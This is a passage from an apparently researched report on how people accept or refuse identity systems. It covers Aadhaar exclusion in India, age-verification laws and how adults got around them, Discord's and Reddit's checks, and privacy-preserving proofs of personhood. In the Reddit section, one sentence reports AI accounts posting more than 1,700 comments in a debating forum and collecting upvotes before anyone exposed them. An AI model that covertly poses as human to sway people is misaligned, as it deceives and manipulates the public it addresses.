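Digitale Gesellschaft, which had led the campaign against the private e-ID, now wants the state to introduce its own. In September, its *Jetzt E-ID sicher einführen statt weiter warten* (2026) called for a secure introduction without further delay.

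## Aadhaar: enrolment of a billion people and those it shut out

Aadhaar is India's identification system. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), records a resident's fingerprints, irises and face and issues a 12-digit number. Enrolment began in 2010, and by 2019 about 1.2 billion people had enrolled, more than 90% of the population. Refusal did little to hold back Aadhaar, which is a reason to doubt that it will hold back proof of personhood.

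Part of the explanation is that people needed the number to get subsidised food, much as people in wartime Britain had needed an identity card. But most of the recorded harm fell on people who did not object to Aadhaar. They wanted a number and couldn't get one, or had one and still didn't receive their rations.

### Very few people stayed out by choice

*State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger et al., 2019) reported on two national surveys, a short one of 147,868 people and a longer one of 19,209. Of all adults, 95% had an Aadhaar number, 3% (about 28 million people) did not, and the rest did not know or did not answer. Among the adults without a number, 95% said they wanted one and 5% said they had chosen not to enrol. If that 5% held across the country, about 1.4 million adults, or 0.15% of all adults, were staying out by choice. This estimate is rough because the longer survey covered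 only 17 of India's states and territories, but it is far below the 8% of British people who told YouGov they would refuse to join the identity register.

Many of those who wanted an Aadhaar number had no enrolment centre nearby or found it closed, while others did not know where to go or lacked documents. About a third of those who wanted a number had tried to enrol and failed. In Assam only 10% of residents had enrolled, because a dispute over immigration from Bangladesh had delayed the issuing of numbers. About 30% of homeless people and 27% of people who identified as third gender had no number. Ankita, a 40-year-old trans woman in Bangalore, told the researchers that with a card "I will be able to say that I am also a human being". She had tried to enrol four times in four years, but staff would not let her into the enrolment centre.

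Compulsion only partly explains the high enrolment. Aadhaar was the first identity document for 8% of people, and 49% had used it to get a service, such as a pension or a bank account, for the first time. Satisfaction was 92% overall and 67% among those who had lost access to a service because of a problem with Aadhaar. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity, paid for the research behind these figures, but the researchers published their data for others to check.

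The surveys are less useful for estimating how many people objected but enrolled anyway, because someone who disliked the scan but needed rations would be counted as just another Aadhaar holder. The researchers also say their surveys could not answer questions about privacy and surveillance worries. They did find that 72% of people liked having one ID that everyone accepts, and that almost half of this group worried about linking it to too many services.

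### How a voluntary number became necessary

No law obliges every Indian resident to enrol. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 gives residents a right to a number, but Section 7 lets the government demand it from people who claim welfare. The Act's stated purpose is the "targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services" (Governance Now, *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare*, 2026). By 2019, 82% of Aadhaar holders had used the number for food rations and 86% for subsidised cooking gas. Poor families could not do without the number, although residents who needed neither benefit could do so fairly easily.

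Opponents challenged the system in the Supreme Court, where K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had filed the first petition in 2012. Their objections included privacy, surveillance and the exclusion of poor people. In September 2018 a majority of the judges upheld Section 7, so the government could keep demanding the number for welfare, but they did not let private companies demand it.

The judges knew that fingerprint checks could fail. *Aadhaar Failures* (Khera, 2019) reports that Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for the majority, called exclusion an important issue but accepted the government's assurance that exemptions and overrides were in place. Khera, an economist who has studied Indian welfare for years, reports that these safeguards rarely worked in practice. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* criticised the court for finding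 no substantial evidence that Aadhaar led to exclusion.

The limit on companies was also weaker in practice than in law. Totapally and colleagues surveyed people eight to twelve months after the judgment. More than half of those who had shown Aadhaar to get a bank account or SIM card said that the provider accepted nothing else, even after the ruling. About 65% wrongly believed that the law still required Aadhaar for bank accounts, SIM cards and school enrolment.

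### From the enrolment centre to the ration shop

A person has to get through four steps to collect food with Aadhaar, and can fail at each of them:

1. Enrolment: an operator records the person's name, date of birth, gender and address, takes a photograph, and scans ten fingers and both eyes. Parwati Devi, a waste worker in Lucknow, could not get a number because leprosy had damaged her fingers, and so could not get her disability pension or rations, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *When Mula was felled by 'financial inclusion'*. The rules allow exceptions for such people, but Khera found that enrolment centres often did not offer them.
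2. Uniqueness check: UIDAI searches its records for the newcomer's fingers and eyes. As with World's iris codes, a false match turns away an honest person, and a missed one gives somebody a second number.
3. Linking: an official adds the number to the person's ration card or pension record. Sanni Tuti's link failed because Aadhaar had her name misspelt. Daniel Topo, a migrant worker, was away when officials did the linking and missed the deadline.
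4. Authentication: at the shop, the person puts a finger on a scanner. The system compares the print only with the record under that person's number, so the size of the register no longer matters. The usual problem is that a worn or dirty finger does not match its owner's record.

Failures in the first two steps lower the enrolment rate because they leave people without a number, but failures in the last two do not, because they affect people already counted as enrolled.

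It is hard to say how well the uniqueness check works. UIDAI's own figures have shown more Aadhaar numbers than residents in several states, and Delhi's total in 2015 was 128% of its adult population. UIDAI blamed old census figures and migration, and Governance Now adds that the agency was slow to cancel the numbers of people who had died. The surplus therefore does not prove that many people enrolled twice, although Khera mentions a few documented duplicates.

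Larger households are less likely to be refused rations because of failed authentication, since any member on the ration card may usually scan a finger for the whole family. If each member fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, a household with *m* members gets no rations with probability *p*^*m*. Khera cites a press report in which UIDAI put the failure rate for government services at 12%. At that rate, a family of four would fail about twice in 10,000 visits, while a widow living alone would fail about one time in eight. Real families fail somewhat more often, since a lost internet connection stops everyone and people who do manual work together may all have worn fingers. Even so, a system can work for nearly every household and still regularly fail old people who live alone.

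Most authentication failures do not recur the next month. In Andhra Pradesh, 94,030 ration cards failed authentication in December 2017, 92% of them because the biometrics did not match, according to the Indian School of Business's *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*. Only 5,264 of those cards had also failed in November. However, this count would miss anyone who failed in November and did not come back in December.

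### The Jharkhand trial

India sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. Some of it never reaches them because dealers give short measure or record false sales. Officials hoped fingerprint checks would reduce these losses, which they call leakage. An early sign of trouble came from Ranchi, a district of the poor eastern state of Jharkhand. After the checks became compulsory there, households received only 49% of the grain due to them, according to an analysis by the economist Jean Drèze that Scroll.in reported. But that figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall the checks caused.

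For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial with the Jharkhand government, which introduced identity checks in a random order across 132 sub-districts. This let them compare areas that got the scanners early with areas still using paper ledgers. The sample represented 15.1 million people, they wrote in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an online exchange with their critics.

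The checks alone did not reduce leakage. The state kept sending each dealer enough grain for every household, so dealers could keep whatever people failed to collect. Households made more wasted trips to the shop, presumably because their fingerprints did not match. The researchers estimated that exclusion rose by 2.4%, with the rise concentrated among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the checks began. The effects were no worse in places with poor data coverage, so better internet access alone would probably not have solved the problem.

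Drèze, Khera and two colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from a smaller survey, in June 2017, of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages. They called the checks "pain without gain". Widows, elderly people and manual workers had the most trouble, as one would expect from the size of their households. The two studies' agreement is strong evidence because they used different methods and the two teams disagree about much else.

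The main disagreement is about what happened next. In July 2017 Jharkhand began "reconciliation", which meant deducting the grain each dealer should still have had in stock from his next delivery. If the digital records showed that a household had not collected its 20 kilograms, the dealer would get 20 kilograms less the following month. Dealers could no longer profit from recording false sales. But the policy also changed how they treated customers whose fingerprints would not scan, because a dealer who gave them rice anyway would now have to pay for it himself.

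The state also applied the rule retroactively. On paper, the average dealer in the areas that had started early held more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, about a month's supply. Many dealers had already sold it, so when the state cut their deliveries, they had nothing to hand out. In the first month, another 1.6 million people in those areas, about 13% of beneficiaries there, received no rations. Dealers and customers complained, and the government suspended the policy within four months.

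Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in their part of *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, describe this as another disaster and say it is misleading to present it as evidence that Aadhaar reduced corruption. In their view, the state briefly recovered some of what dealers had stolen earlier, partly at the expense of cardholders' rations. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that leakage did fall. Over the four months, 51% of the cut in deliveries reduced leakage and 49% reduced what households received. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop. Even before the policy began, dealers in the early areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests that they expected to be able to steal less.

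Muralidharan and colleagues have the stronger case about the cause, since nobody has offered another explanation for a drop in exactly those goods in exactly that month. But the state soon abandoned the policy, and four months is too short to show that the reduction would have lasted. They estimate that leakage would still have fallen, without significant harm to households, if the state had ignored old stocks and started every dealer from zero. That is plausible, though nobody tried it during the study. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

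The same team had earlier studied fingerprint smartcards for pensions and public-works wages in Andhra Pradesh, where leakage fell and recipients were better off. They attribute the difference mainly to the aims of the two governments. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and let staff override failed scans generously, whereas Jharkhand wanted to save money and had no working override. But Khera reports that 20,000 pensioners in Andhra Pradesh could not get their pensions despite a functioning exemption.

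### The government's answers

Defenders of Aadhaar can fairly say that most people who miss out on welfare in India do so for other reasons. Totapally and colleagues asked people about their most recent experience with two large programmes and whether they had lost any of three main benefits they used to receive.

| What people missed | Because of Aadhaar | For other known reasons |
|---|---|---|
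| Work under the rural jobs scheme, last time they tried | 1% | 31% |
| A pension payment, last time they expected one | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Rations, jobs-scheme work or a pension that they used to receive | 0.8% | 3.3% |

An earlier survey of 2,947 rural households in three states also found that other causes, such as shops having no grain, excluded many more people than Aadhaar problems did. Ajay Bhushan Pandey, then head of UIDAI, responded in a statement from Omidyar Network. He said that exclusion from rations was small and due to failures of local administration, and that the law provided other means of identification for people whose authentication failed.

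The same three-state survey put Aadhaar-related exclusion from rations at 0.8% to 2.2%, or two million (20 lakh) people a month, according to Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar*. Pandey was partly right about other means of identification. In 2019, 3.2% of ration users had their fingerprint rejected at their last attempt but received food anyway, while 1.5% had it rejected and received nothing, so the fallback worked about two times in three.

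The evidence for the government's claims about fraud is weaker. In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar and listed the removal of these "fake" cards among its achievements. Its figures for the number cancelled ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze and colleagues point out that data from the randomised trial contradict the claim that the cards were fake. Most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others, and at most 3% of all cards had been fake. Cancelling a real household's card saves as much money as cancelling a fake one, so the amount saved is not evidence of fraud.

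Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its ration card in this way, died on September 28, 2017, after prolonged hunger. Khera and other researchers and activists have documented 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that they trace to compulsory Aadhaar. The cause of each death is difficult to establish from outside, and some of these people might have died anyway. But losing food rations can cause a kind of harm that a lost bank account or a blocked login rarely does.

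### Those who said no in Mizoram

The clearest cases of principled refusal come from Mizoram, a small, mostly Christian state in the north-east. Governance Now's *Mizoram wants census deadline extension* reported that about 1,000 families refused to be included while officials were collecting details for the 2011 census and a linked population register. The government planned to use the register to prepare the new identity numbers, which the families feared were the mark of the beast. They objected to the number but not to the census itself. NDTV's *No enumeration for 3000 superstitious people* reported that some relented when officials visited them, but most said they were ready to face any punishment.

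A later round of biometric enrolment met more resistance. In Vairengte, a town on the border with Assam, 3,481 people refused to enrol, according to Business Standard's *More than 3,000 people in Vairengte reject BME*. Officials said they had also stayed out of the census, for fear of the same number. They make up about 0.3% of Mizoram's 1.1 million people. That share is a minimum, because the count covers one town and officials had so far enrolled only 105,548 of the 864,760 people on their list. People in Meghalaya, another mostly Christian state in the region, voiced similar fears, according to Scroll.in. Only 39% of residents there had an Aadhaar number by 2019, but Totapally and colleagues link this to official concerns about who was a legal resident.

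Some of the objectors formed a group called Mizos Against Biometric Enrolment. While the Supreme Court was considering Aadhaar, they told Northeast Now they would not go to court themselves, but "we will not budge" even if the verdict went against them. A petitioner from Mumbai went to court to ask for an exemption on religious grounds. The 2018 judgment left Section 7 in force for welfare, so objectors who needed rations had to rely on local officials.

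In Mizoram those officials were lenient. The state's food department said that members of the group, a few thousand people who openly refused Aadhaar, were still receiving their rations without needing a formal exemption. In Jharkhand, a far larger number of people who had no objection to Aadhaar lost their ration cards, and with them their food, because nobody had linked the cards to their Aadhaar numbers. The outcomes differed because the states treated a missing number differently, and Mizoram's leniency depended on officials who could change their minds.

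This also means that we can't tell from Mizoram how many people would keep refusing if they lost their food as a result. The members of the group never faced that choice. They said they would keep refusing, and their readiness to face punishment makes this believable for some of them.

### From fingers to faces and phones

India has since moved beyond fingerprints. In 2025 the ministry in charge of its nutrition programme, which feeds young children and pregnant women through village childcare centres, made face recognition part of collecting take-home rations. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone, and software compares the picture with an earlier one. By May 2026 the programme's tracking app had 89.3 million people registered, according to IANS's *‘Poshan Tracker’ logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026).

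Face recognition should help some of the people whom fingerprint scanners rejected, because manual work doesn't wear away a face. But the check is on one named mother, whereas large families could send whichever member scanned best to the ration shop. It also depends on a working phone and a worker who knows what to do when the match fails.

Uttar Pradesh uses one-time codes in its take-home ration system, which reaches about 15.6 million people, according to Prokerala's *From ration distribution to digital monitoring*. Codes sent by phone suit people who object to scans, but they can exclude people who have no phone or whose number on file is outdated. In 2019, only 39% of adult Aadhaar holders had linked a correct phone number.

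*Anganwadis*, Kesharwani's 2026 report on India's childcare centres, found that Aadhaar verification had reached 99.93% while the share of people receiving supplementary food was falling. A high verification rate therefore doesn't show that people are being fed, and these figures don't show whether verification caused the fall.

Some newer rules include a fallback. In October 2026 the government made Aadhaar a requirement for a children's scholarship, but stated in its notice that no child would lose the money for lacking a number or failing authentication. Officials would check other documents instead, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). As reported, the clause does not require a reason for lacking a number, so it could cover families that refuse to enrol as well as those that tried and failed. Whether it does will depend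 on the clerks, as it did with the earlier exemptions.

That same month a minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, questioned whether Aadhaar was good enough for welfare, complaining that anyone could get a card made within five minutes. He proposed identifying recipients by biometrics and their voter card. After protests, he said the voter card would supplement Aadhaar rather than replace it. Governance Now reported that no formal order had followed by mid-November, and warned that a revision of the electoral rolls had just removed about 130 million names.

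The proposal could also affect people who refuse on principle. ThePrint's *Mizoram CEO meets church members who opted not to be voters* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Mizoram's chief electoral officer visited members of the Delete Church in the town of Champhai, who stay off the electoral roll for religious reasons. So far this has meant that they cannot vote, but they could also lose their benefits if welfare came to require a voter card.

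## Age checks online: refusal by leaving or going around

A person who doesn't want to show a website their face or passport can usually go to a different site, whereas Indians who needed subsidised food could rarely do without Aadhaar. Laws that make websites check ages have therefore led people to refuse by leaving or getting round the check, without telling anyone why.

Age-check laws are the first mass test of whether people will show their face or a document to use ordinary websites, and millions have now had to decide. These checks often require the same things as proof of personhood, though they don't prove personhood themselves.

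In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. By January 2026, 25 US states had age-verification laws in force, and 16 states specified government identity documents, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Britain began enforcing checks for pornography and some other harmful material on July 25, 2025. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, and Britain plans its own under-16 ban for spring 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU pauses national social media bans for a year, starting with Austria* that the European Commission told EU countries in October 2026 to pause new national bans for 12 months because it wants a single European law.

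### What a visitor hands over

The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, lists seven methods that can satisfy British law. Most websites hire an outside company to run the check, and several told Ofcom that they receive only a pass or a fail. The checking company therefore usually learns more about the visitor than the website does.

| Method | What the visitor supplies | What others can learn |
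|---|---|---|
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | The checking company sees the face, unless the software runs entirely on the visitor's device |
| Identity document | A picture of the document, usually with a selfie to match | The checking company sees the face, name and date of birth |
| Credit card | Card details | The payment company sees who holds the card |
| Bank record | Permission for the bank to confirm their age | The bank learns that its customer is proving their age |
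| Phone record | A mobile number | The checking company sees the number, and the phone operator learns of the request |
| Email address | An address | The checking company looks up where else the owner has used it |
| Digital identity service | A proof of age from an app or wallet | The website can learn only that the person is over 18 |

Face estimation accounted for 68% of the checks completed on the 19 pornography services Ofcom studied. The software estimates a person's age from a picture and can be wrong by several years. To keep out 17-year-olds, a site may accept only people who look, for example, at least 25 and ask everyone else for different evidence. A 20-year-old willing to show their face may therefore have to show a passport as well. Across all the services in Ofcom's sample, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check passed it, but some of the rest will have been adults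 who then passed by another method.

Digital identity services can reveal the least to the website. Of the 19 pornography services, 12 offered them, but they made up only 2% of completed checks. One provider dropped the option after a week because the process was long and people gave up. Another provider offered five methods, not including face estimation, and 55% of its completed checks used an email address. People may have chosen email because it showed neither their face nor their name, or because it was quick.

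### Closed sites in the United States

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to measure how people responded when the state laws took effect. It compared Pornhub and XVideos, two of the largest pornography sites. Pornhub either checked ages or withdrew from a state, while XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

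The researchers estimated what would have happened without a law using synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for each state from states without one. Suppose that before 2023 Louisiana's searches for Pornhub rose and fell like a mixture of 60% of state A's and 40% of state B's. If the search index later stands at 80 in A and 70 in B, the forecast for Louisiana is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76. If the real figure is 37, the law has cut searches by about 51%. The study used a more flexible version that could handle many states whose laws started on different dates. The researchers published their hypotheses and main method in advance, then checked the results against 3,200 estimates from other reasonable versions of the analysis.

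*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the three months after an age-verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below the forecast. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% above the forecast, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) were 23.6% above it. A VPN sends a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that the visitor appears to be in a place without the law.

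The percentages can't be added up to show how many people moved, because Google scales each search term separately. Google also doesn't give the searchers' ages, and some were presumably children the laws were meant to stop.

A bigger problem with reading the 51% as refusal is that Pornhub blocked everyone in nearly every state with a law, so visitors had no check to refuse. Louisiana is a better test, because Pornhub stayed open there and learned from the state's system only that a visitor was over 18. Yet the effects were much the same as in the states where it closed. The check seems to have put people off even though it revealed very little, perhaps because many of them didn't know how little it revealed or didn't believe it.

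Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could follow people more directly, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. For every 100 hours that the panel had spent on the top 25 pornography sites:

- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the laws, and could carry on as before.
- 30 hours continued on sites that had restricted access, apparently through VPNs.
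- 10 hours moved from those sites to ones that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

When Pornhub closed in their state, adults got around the block for about three fifths of their previous time on the site and gave up only about a fifth. The VPN figure is an inference, since the records show visits to Pornhub after it closed in a state but not how people got in. The panel also left out minors and anything people watched in private browsing. The indirect evidence about teenagers is contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also have cut back less, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children.

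### Britain after July 2025

In Britain, the biggest sites stayed open and offered an age check, so people could accept or refuse it, and many accepted. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months, although one person could account for several.

Many others left. Pornhub said its number of British visitors had fallen by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Pornhub has an interest in showing that the checks hurt sites that obey the law, but Ofcom's traffic data also showed a sharp fall at sites with checks. Across about 21,000 adult sites, estimated daily visitors fell by roughly a third. The Free Speech Coalition, an American industry group that has fought age-check laws in court, says in its *Appendix* that fewer than 20% of visitors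 are willing to complete a check.

Some of the missing visitors had moved to sites without age checks. Of the 17 sites Ofcom followed that never introduced checks, ten gained traffic, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Ofcom can't tell what people use the VPNs for, and its traffic data don't count those who turn one on before they start browsing, so viewing probably fell by less than a third.

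In a survey for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 45% of adult porn users said they had visited sites without age checks and 29% said they had used a VPN to avoid a check, according to *Nearly half of UK porn users bypass age checks after new law*. Of those who visited unregulated sites, 39% had seen something that made them uncomfortable, and ISPreview reports that 40% had been put off going back to the same site.

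### Why adults stayed away

Ofcom attributes the fall in traffic at sites with checks to several causes, including VPNs, moves to other sites and a reluctance to share personal data. Traffic figures can't distinguish people who refused on principle from those who had no suitable document, looked too young or couldn't be bothered, or from the children the law was meant to keep out.

Ofcom's *Proving age to access online pornography* (2026) reports a survey of people aged 16 and over who had viewed pornography online. Among those who had stopped viewing it because they were worried about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share personal information with such sites, 75% feared it would not be protected, and 71% distrusted the companies that check ages. Among current users who chose not to prove their age, 96% had some concern about personal data.

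People picked their reasons from a list, which makes each reason look more common, as it did in the Swiss e-ID surveys. The 76% also covers only people who had already said that proving their age was the problem. Privacy was clearly a common reason among those who refused, but the survey doesn't show how many people refused.

Pornography is also an unusual thing to put behind an age check because people may want to hide that they view it. About half of current users (52%) always view it in private browsing mode, and someone who hides it from their household has a special reason not to show a passport, though they might happily show one to a bank. In a separate Ofcom study of 20 adults, almost everyone supported stricter age checks in principle, but one of them ruled out giving passport details to "a random website". That participant distrusted whoever was collecting the details and might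 have accepted a check by somebody they trusted.

### What happened to the children

Supporters of age checks argue that protecting children justifies some inconvenience to adults. Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of American children said they had seen pornography before they were 13. A check that stops a ten-year-old who has clicked on the wrong link is useful even if a determined 17-year-old can get around it.

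The best evidence that age checks help comes from Ofcom's tracking of devices used by 8 to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of these children reached only sites with checks, and 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Five of the children had also visited pornography sites in an earlier round of tracking, before Pornhub introduced its checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 in the earlier round to eight in the later one.

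But five children are very few, and one 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub went on to try 25 different sites. About 4% of all the children tracked visited sites that showed pornography without a check. The checks seem to work on the sites that have them, but search engines list plenty of sites that don't. To close this gap, Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites have since added checks or blocked British visitors.

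The results on social media are weaker. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who remembered being upset by something inappropriate online fell from 29% to 24%. But when researchers showed them a list of harmful kinds of content, the share who said they had seen at least one was 70% before the law took effect and 73% afterwards.

In Australia, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The number of children affected was harder to establish, since a child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days early insights* (2026) compared a survey from just before and around the start of the rule with another three months later, and found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen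 from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about one fifth. More than 80% of Australian teenagers were still using social media, according to Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*.

In its March compliance report, eSafety (2026) blamed the platforms for the many under-16s who had kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks. It opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. These children were evading a ban rather than refusing to identify themselves, since showing a document would only have proved that they were too young. The Australian figures therefore show how often such checks can fail, but do not measure how many adults object to them.

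Governments may try to block the ways people get around age checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers will be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees need to connect to work, and Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Adults who now avoid the checks would then have to comply or give up the sites that require them, and we would learn more about how strongly they object.

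### Discord's age checks

Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, is harder to leave than a pornography site, which a person can replace in seconds. Someone who leaves Discord may lose touch with the friends who stay.

In 2025 Discord began asking some users in Britain and Australia to scan their face or an identity document before they could see sensitive material, as VGC's *‘We missed the mark’* recounted. Users could appeal the result, and staff at a contractor, 5CA, reviewed these appeals using pictures of identity documents. That October Discord disclosed a breach involving 5CA, which may have exposed pictures of about 70,000 users' government documents, according to Ofcom's report. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, told Ofcom that the system that leaked was never designed for such sensitive data.

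The leak came from the appeals process, so it harmed people who were trying to correct a decision about their age. A company can design a face check that stores nothing and still accumulate passports from the people who fail it. A system's privacy therefore also depends on how it handles people whom the standard check gets wrong.

Four months later, in February 2026, Discord announced that it would extend age checks worldwide from March. GameSpace's *Discord Delays Global Age Verification Rollout After Privacy Backlash* reports that, under the plan, every account would have had teen-appropriate settings unless Discord had confirmed that the owner was an adult. Adults who wanted to enter age-restricted areas or relax certain safety settings would have had to pass a check. Everyone else could have kept chatting without one.

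Many users thought Discord would demand a face scan or identity document from everyone. According to CyberInsider's *Discord delays age verification rollout after community backlash*, this confusion led to a measurable loss of users. *Discord delays global age verification rollout after backlash* noted that TeamSpeak, a rival voice-chat service, reported so much demand that its American hosting reached its limits. Neither article reports how many people left Discord for good, and some may have joined TeamSpeak while keeping their Discord accounts.

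On February 24 Discord postponed the plan to the second half of 2026. Its co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy admitted that the company had "missed the mark", according to PC Gamer's *Discord delays its global age verification after upsetting almost everyone on Earth*. Discord promised more ways to prove age, more information about the companies running the checks, and technical documentation before the launch. It also said face estimation would have to happen entirely on the user's device. The digital rights group EFF (2026) quoted Discord as saying that Persona, an early partner, "did not meet that bar". Discord had already ended its test with Persona in January.

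These changes deal well with the fear that a contractor will leak people's faces. They help less when the software mistakes adults for teenagers and they then need a document, though the extra options might let some of them avoid showing one. They do nothing for people who object to proving their age at all, and EFF has opposed such requirements for years. Still, the backlash led to better terms before the global plan took effect, much as the British petition helped to remove the compulsory part of the digital ID before anyone had to refuse it.

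### Reddit asks for a human

Reddit's check, announced in March 2026, is the clearest case of a large social platform asking accounts to prove that they are human rather than old enough. Tinder and Zoom offer World ID checks too, but as a mark on a profile or a feature for business customers. Reddit had good reason to worry about bots. AI accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum, r/changemyview, and collected over 10,000 upvotes before anyone exposed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Face ID on Reddit?*

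Reddit checks only accounts that behave like bots, for instance by trying to write or post too fast, so most users will never see the check. Reddit lets people use AI to write their posts, so it checks for a person behind the account, not for human writing. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a separate label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, so useful bots don't have to pass as human.

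Reddit's human check started with passkeys and Face ID, and the company is considering adding World ID. Government documents are its least preferred option, but it expects age laws to require them in some places, including Britain, Australia and some US states, according to Slashdot. Chief executive Steve Huffman said he prefers outside tools that hide a user's identity from Reddit and the user's Reddit activity from the outside company, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. However, someone who passes the human check anonymously may still have to show a document to prove their age.

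Checking only suspicious accounts spares most objectors from having to choose, but it is harder on the few people Reddit suspects by mistake. A Discord user who declined the planned age check would have kept a limited account and looked like a teenager or a cautious adult, whereas a Reddit user who declines the human check looks just like a bot. If Reddit restricts the account, it will seem to have caught a bot, and nobody will know that a person refused unless the owner complains.

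## Proving personhood without a body scan

If Reddit adopts World ID, as it is considering, users who object to iris scans will need another way to show that they are human. They could prove that they hold a passport, ask friends to vouch for them, or attend a gathering or solve puzzles at an appointed time. Websites could also require AI agents to identify themselves instead of asking people for proof. All of these methods avoid the scan, but each has a weakness, and most exclude some other group of people.

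### A proof from a passport

The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and photograph, along with the issuing government's digital signature. An app can turn this into a proof of personhood:

1. The owner holds the passport against a phone, and the app copies the signed data from the chip.
2. When a website asks for proof, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I have passport data that one of these governments signed". The website does not learn the owner's name or passport number.
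3. The app also derives a nullifier for that website from the passport data, to expose a second account.

No enrolment office is needed, because governments have already done the checking. Even World, with its network of Orbs, is working on proofs of this general kind. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, September 2026) describes software meant to make zero-knowledge proofs of age and identity simpler on phones.

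The nullifier is the weak point. In the forum example, only Ines's phone held the private key behind her nullifier, but a government may keep a copy of all the data on the passports it issues. If the nullifier depends on that data alone, officials could compute it for every citizen and look for matches in a dissident forum's database. Designers can mix in a secret that the government doesn't know, but then they need a way to stop the owner from picking a new secret for each account.

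Signed data is also easy to copy. A hotel clerk who has read a guest's chip could reuse the data, unless the app requires the chip itself to answer a fresh challenge, which some passports can't do. People with two nationalities can enrol twice. The method also excludes everyone without a passport, a larger group than the 850 million people who have no official document.

A government can instead issue a digital credential to residents it has already identified. Adler and colleagues single out the Person Credential in British Columbia, Canada, as particularly relevant to their proposal. They distinguish such schemes from systems like Estonia's identity card, which lets people sign contracts online but is not meant to hide the cardholder's identity.

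### The European Union's wallet

A 2024 regulation requires every EU country to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, and the wallets are due this month. Each wallet holds a state-signed identity record that must be unique within the country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how websites could use this record to check that a visitor is a person. It notes that, according to a European Commission paper, having the record is sufficient evidence of being human, provided that something limits its reuse.

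If websites asked for the record directly, they could recognise it from one site to the next, and from December 24, 2026, any site that asks a wallet for data will have to register with the authorities. Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer hands out tokens using a blind signature, which lets it sign something without seeing it. In a toy example, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.

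1. Marta's browser picks a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
2. The issuer checks Marta's wallet and signs. It raises 7 to its secret power, 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by the disguise, 2. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on the original token.
4. Marta visits a news site, and her browser shows it 5 and 14. The site cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine.

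The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. They can't match the two pairs even if they compare records, because for any token and any request, there is a disguise that connects them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the secret power.

Each person gets a fixed number of tokens per period, and a site accepts each token only once. If a site trusts several issuers and issuer *i* gives out *k*ᵢ tokens, one person can open at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … sessions there. Porcelli's design deliberately allows a person to use some tokens for an AI agent.

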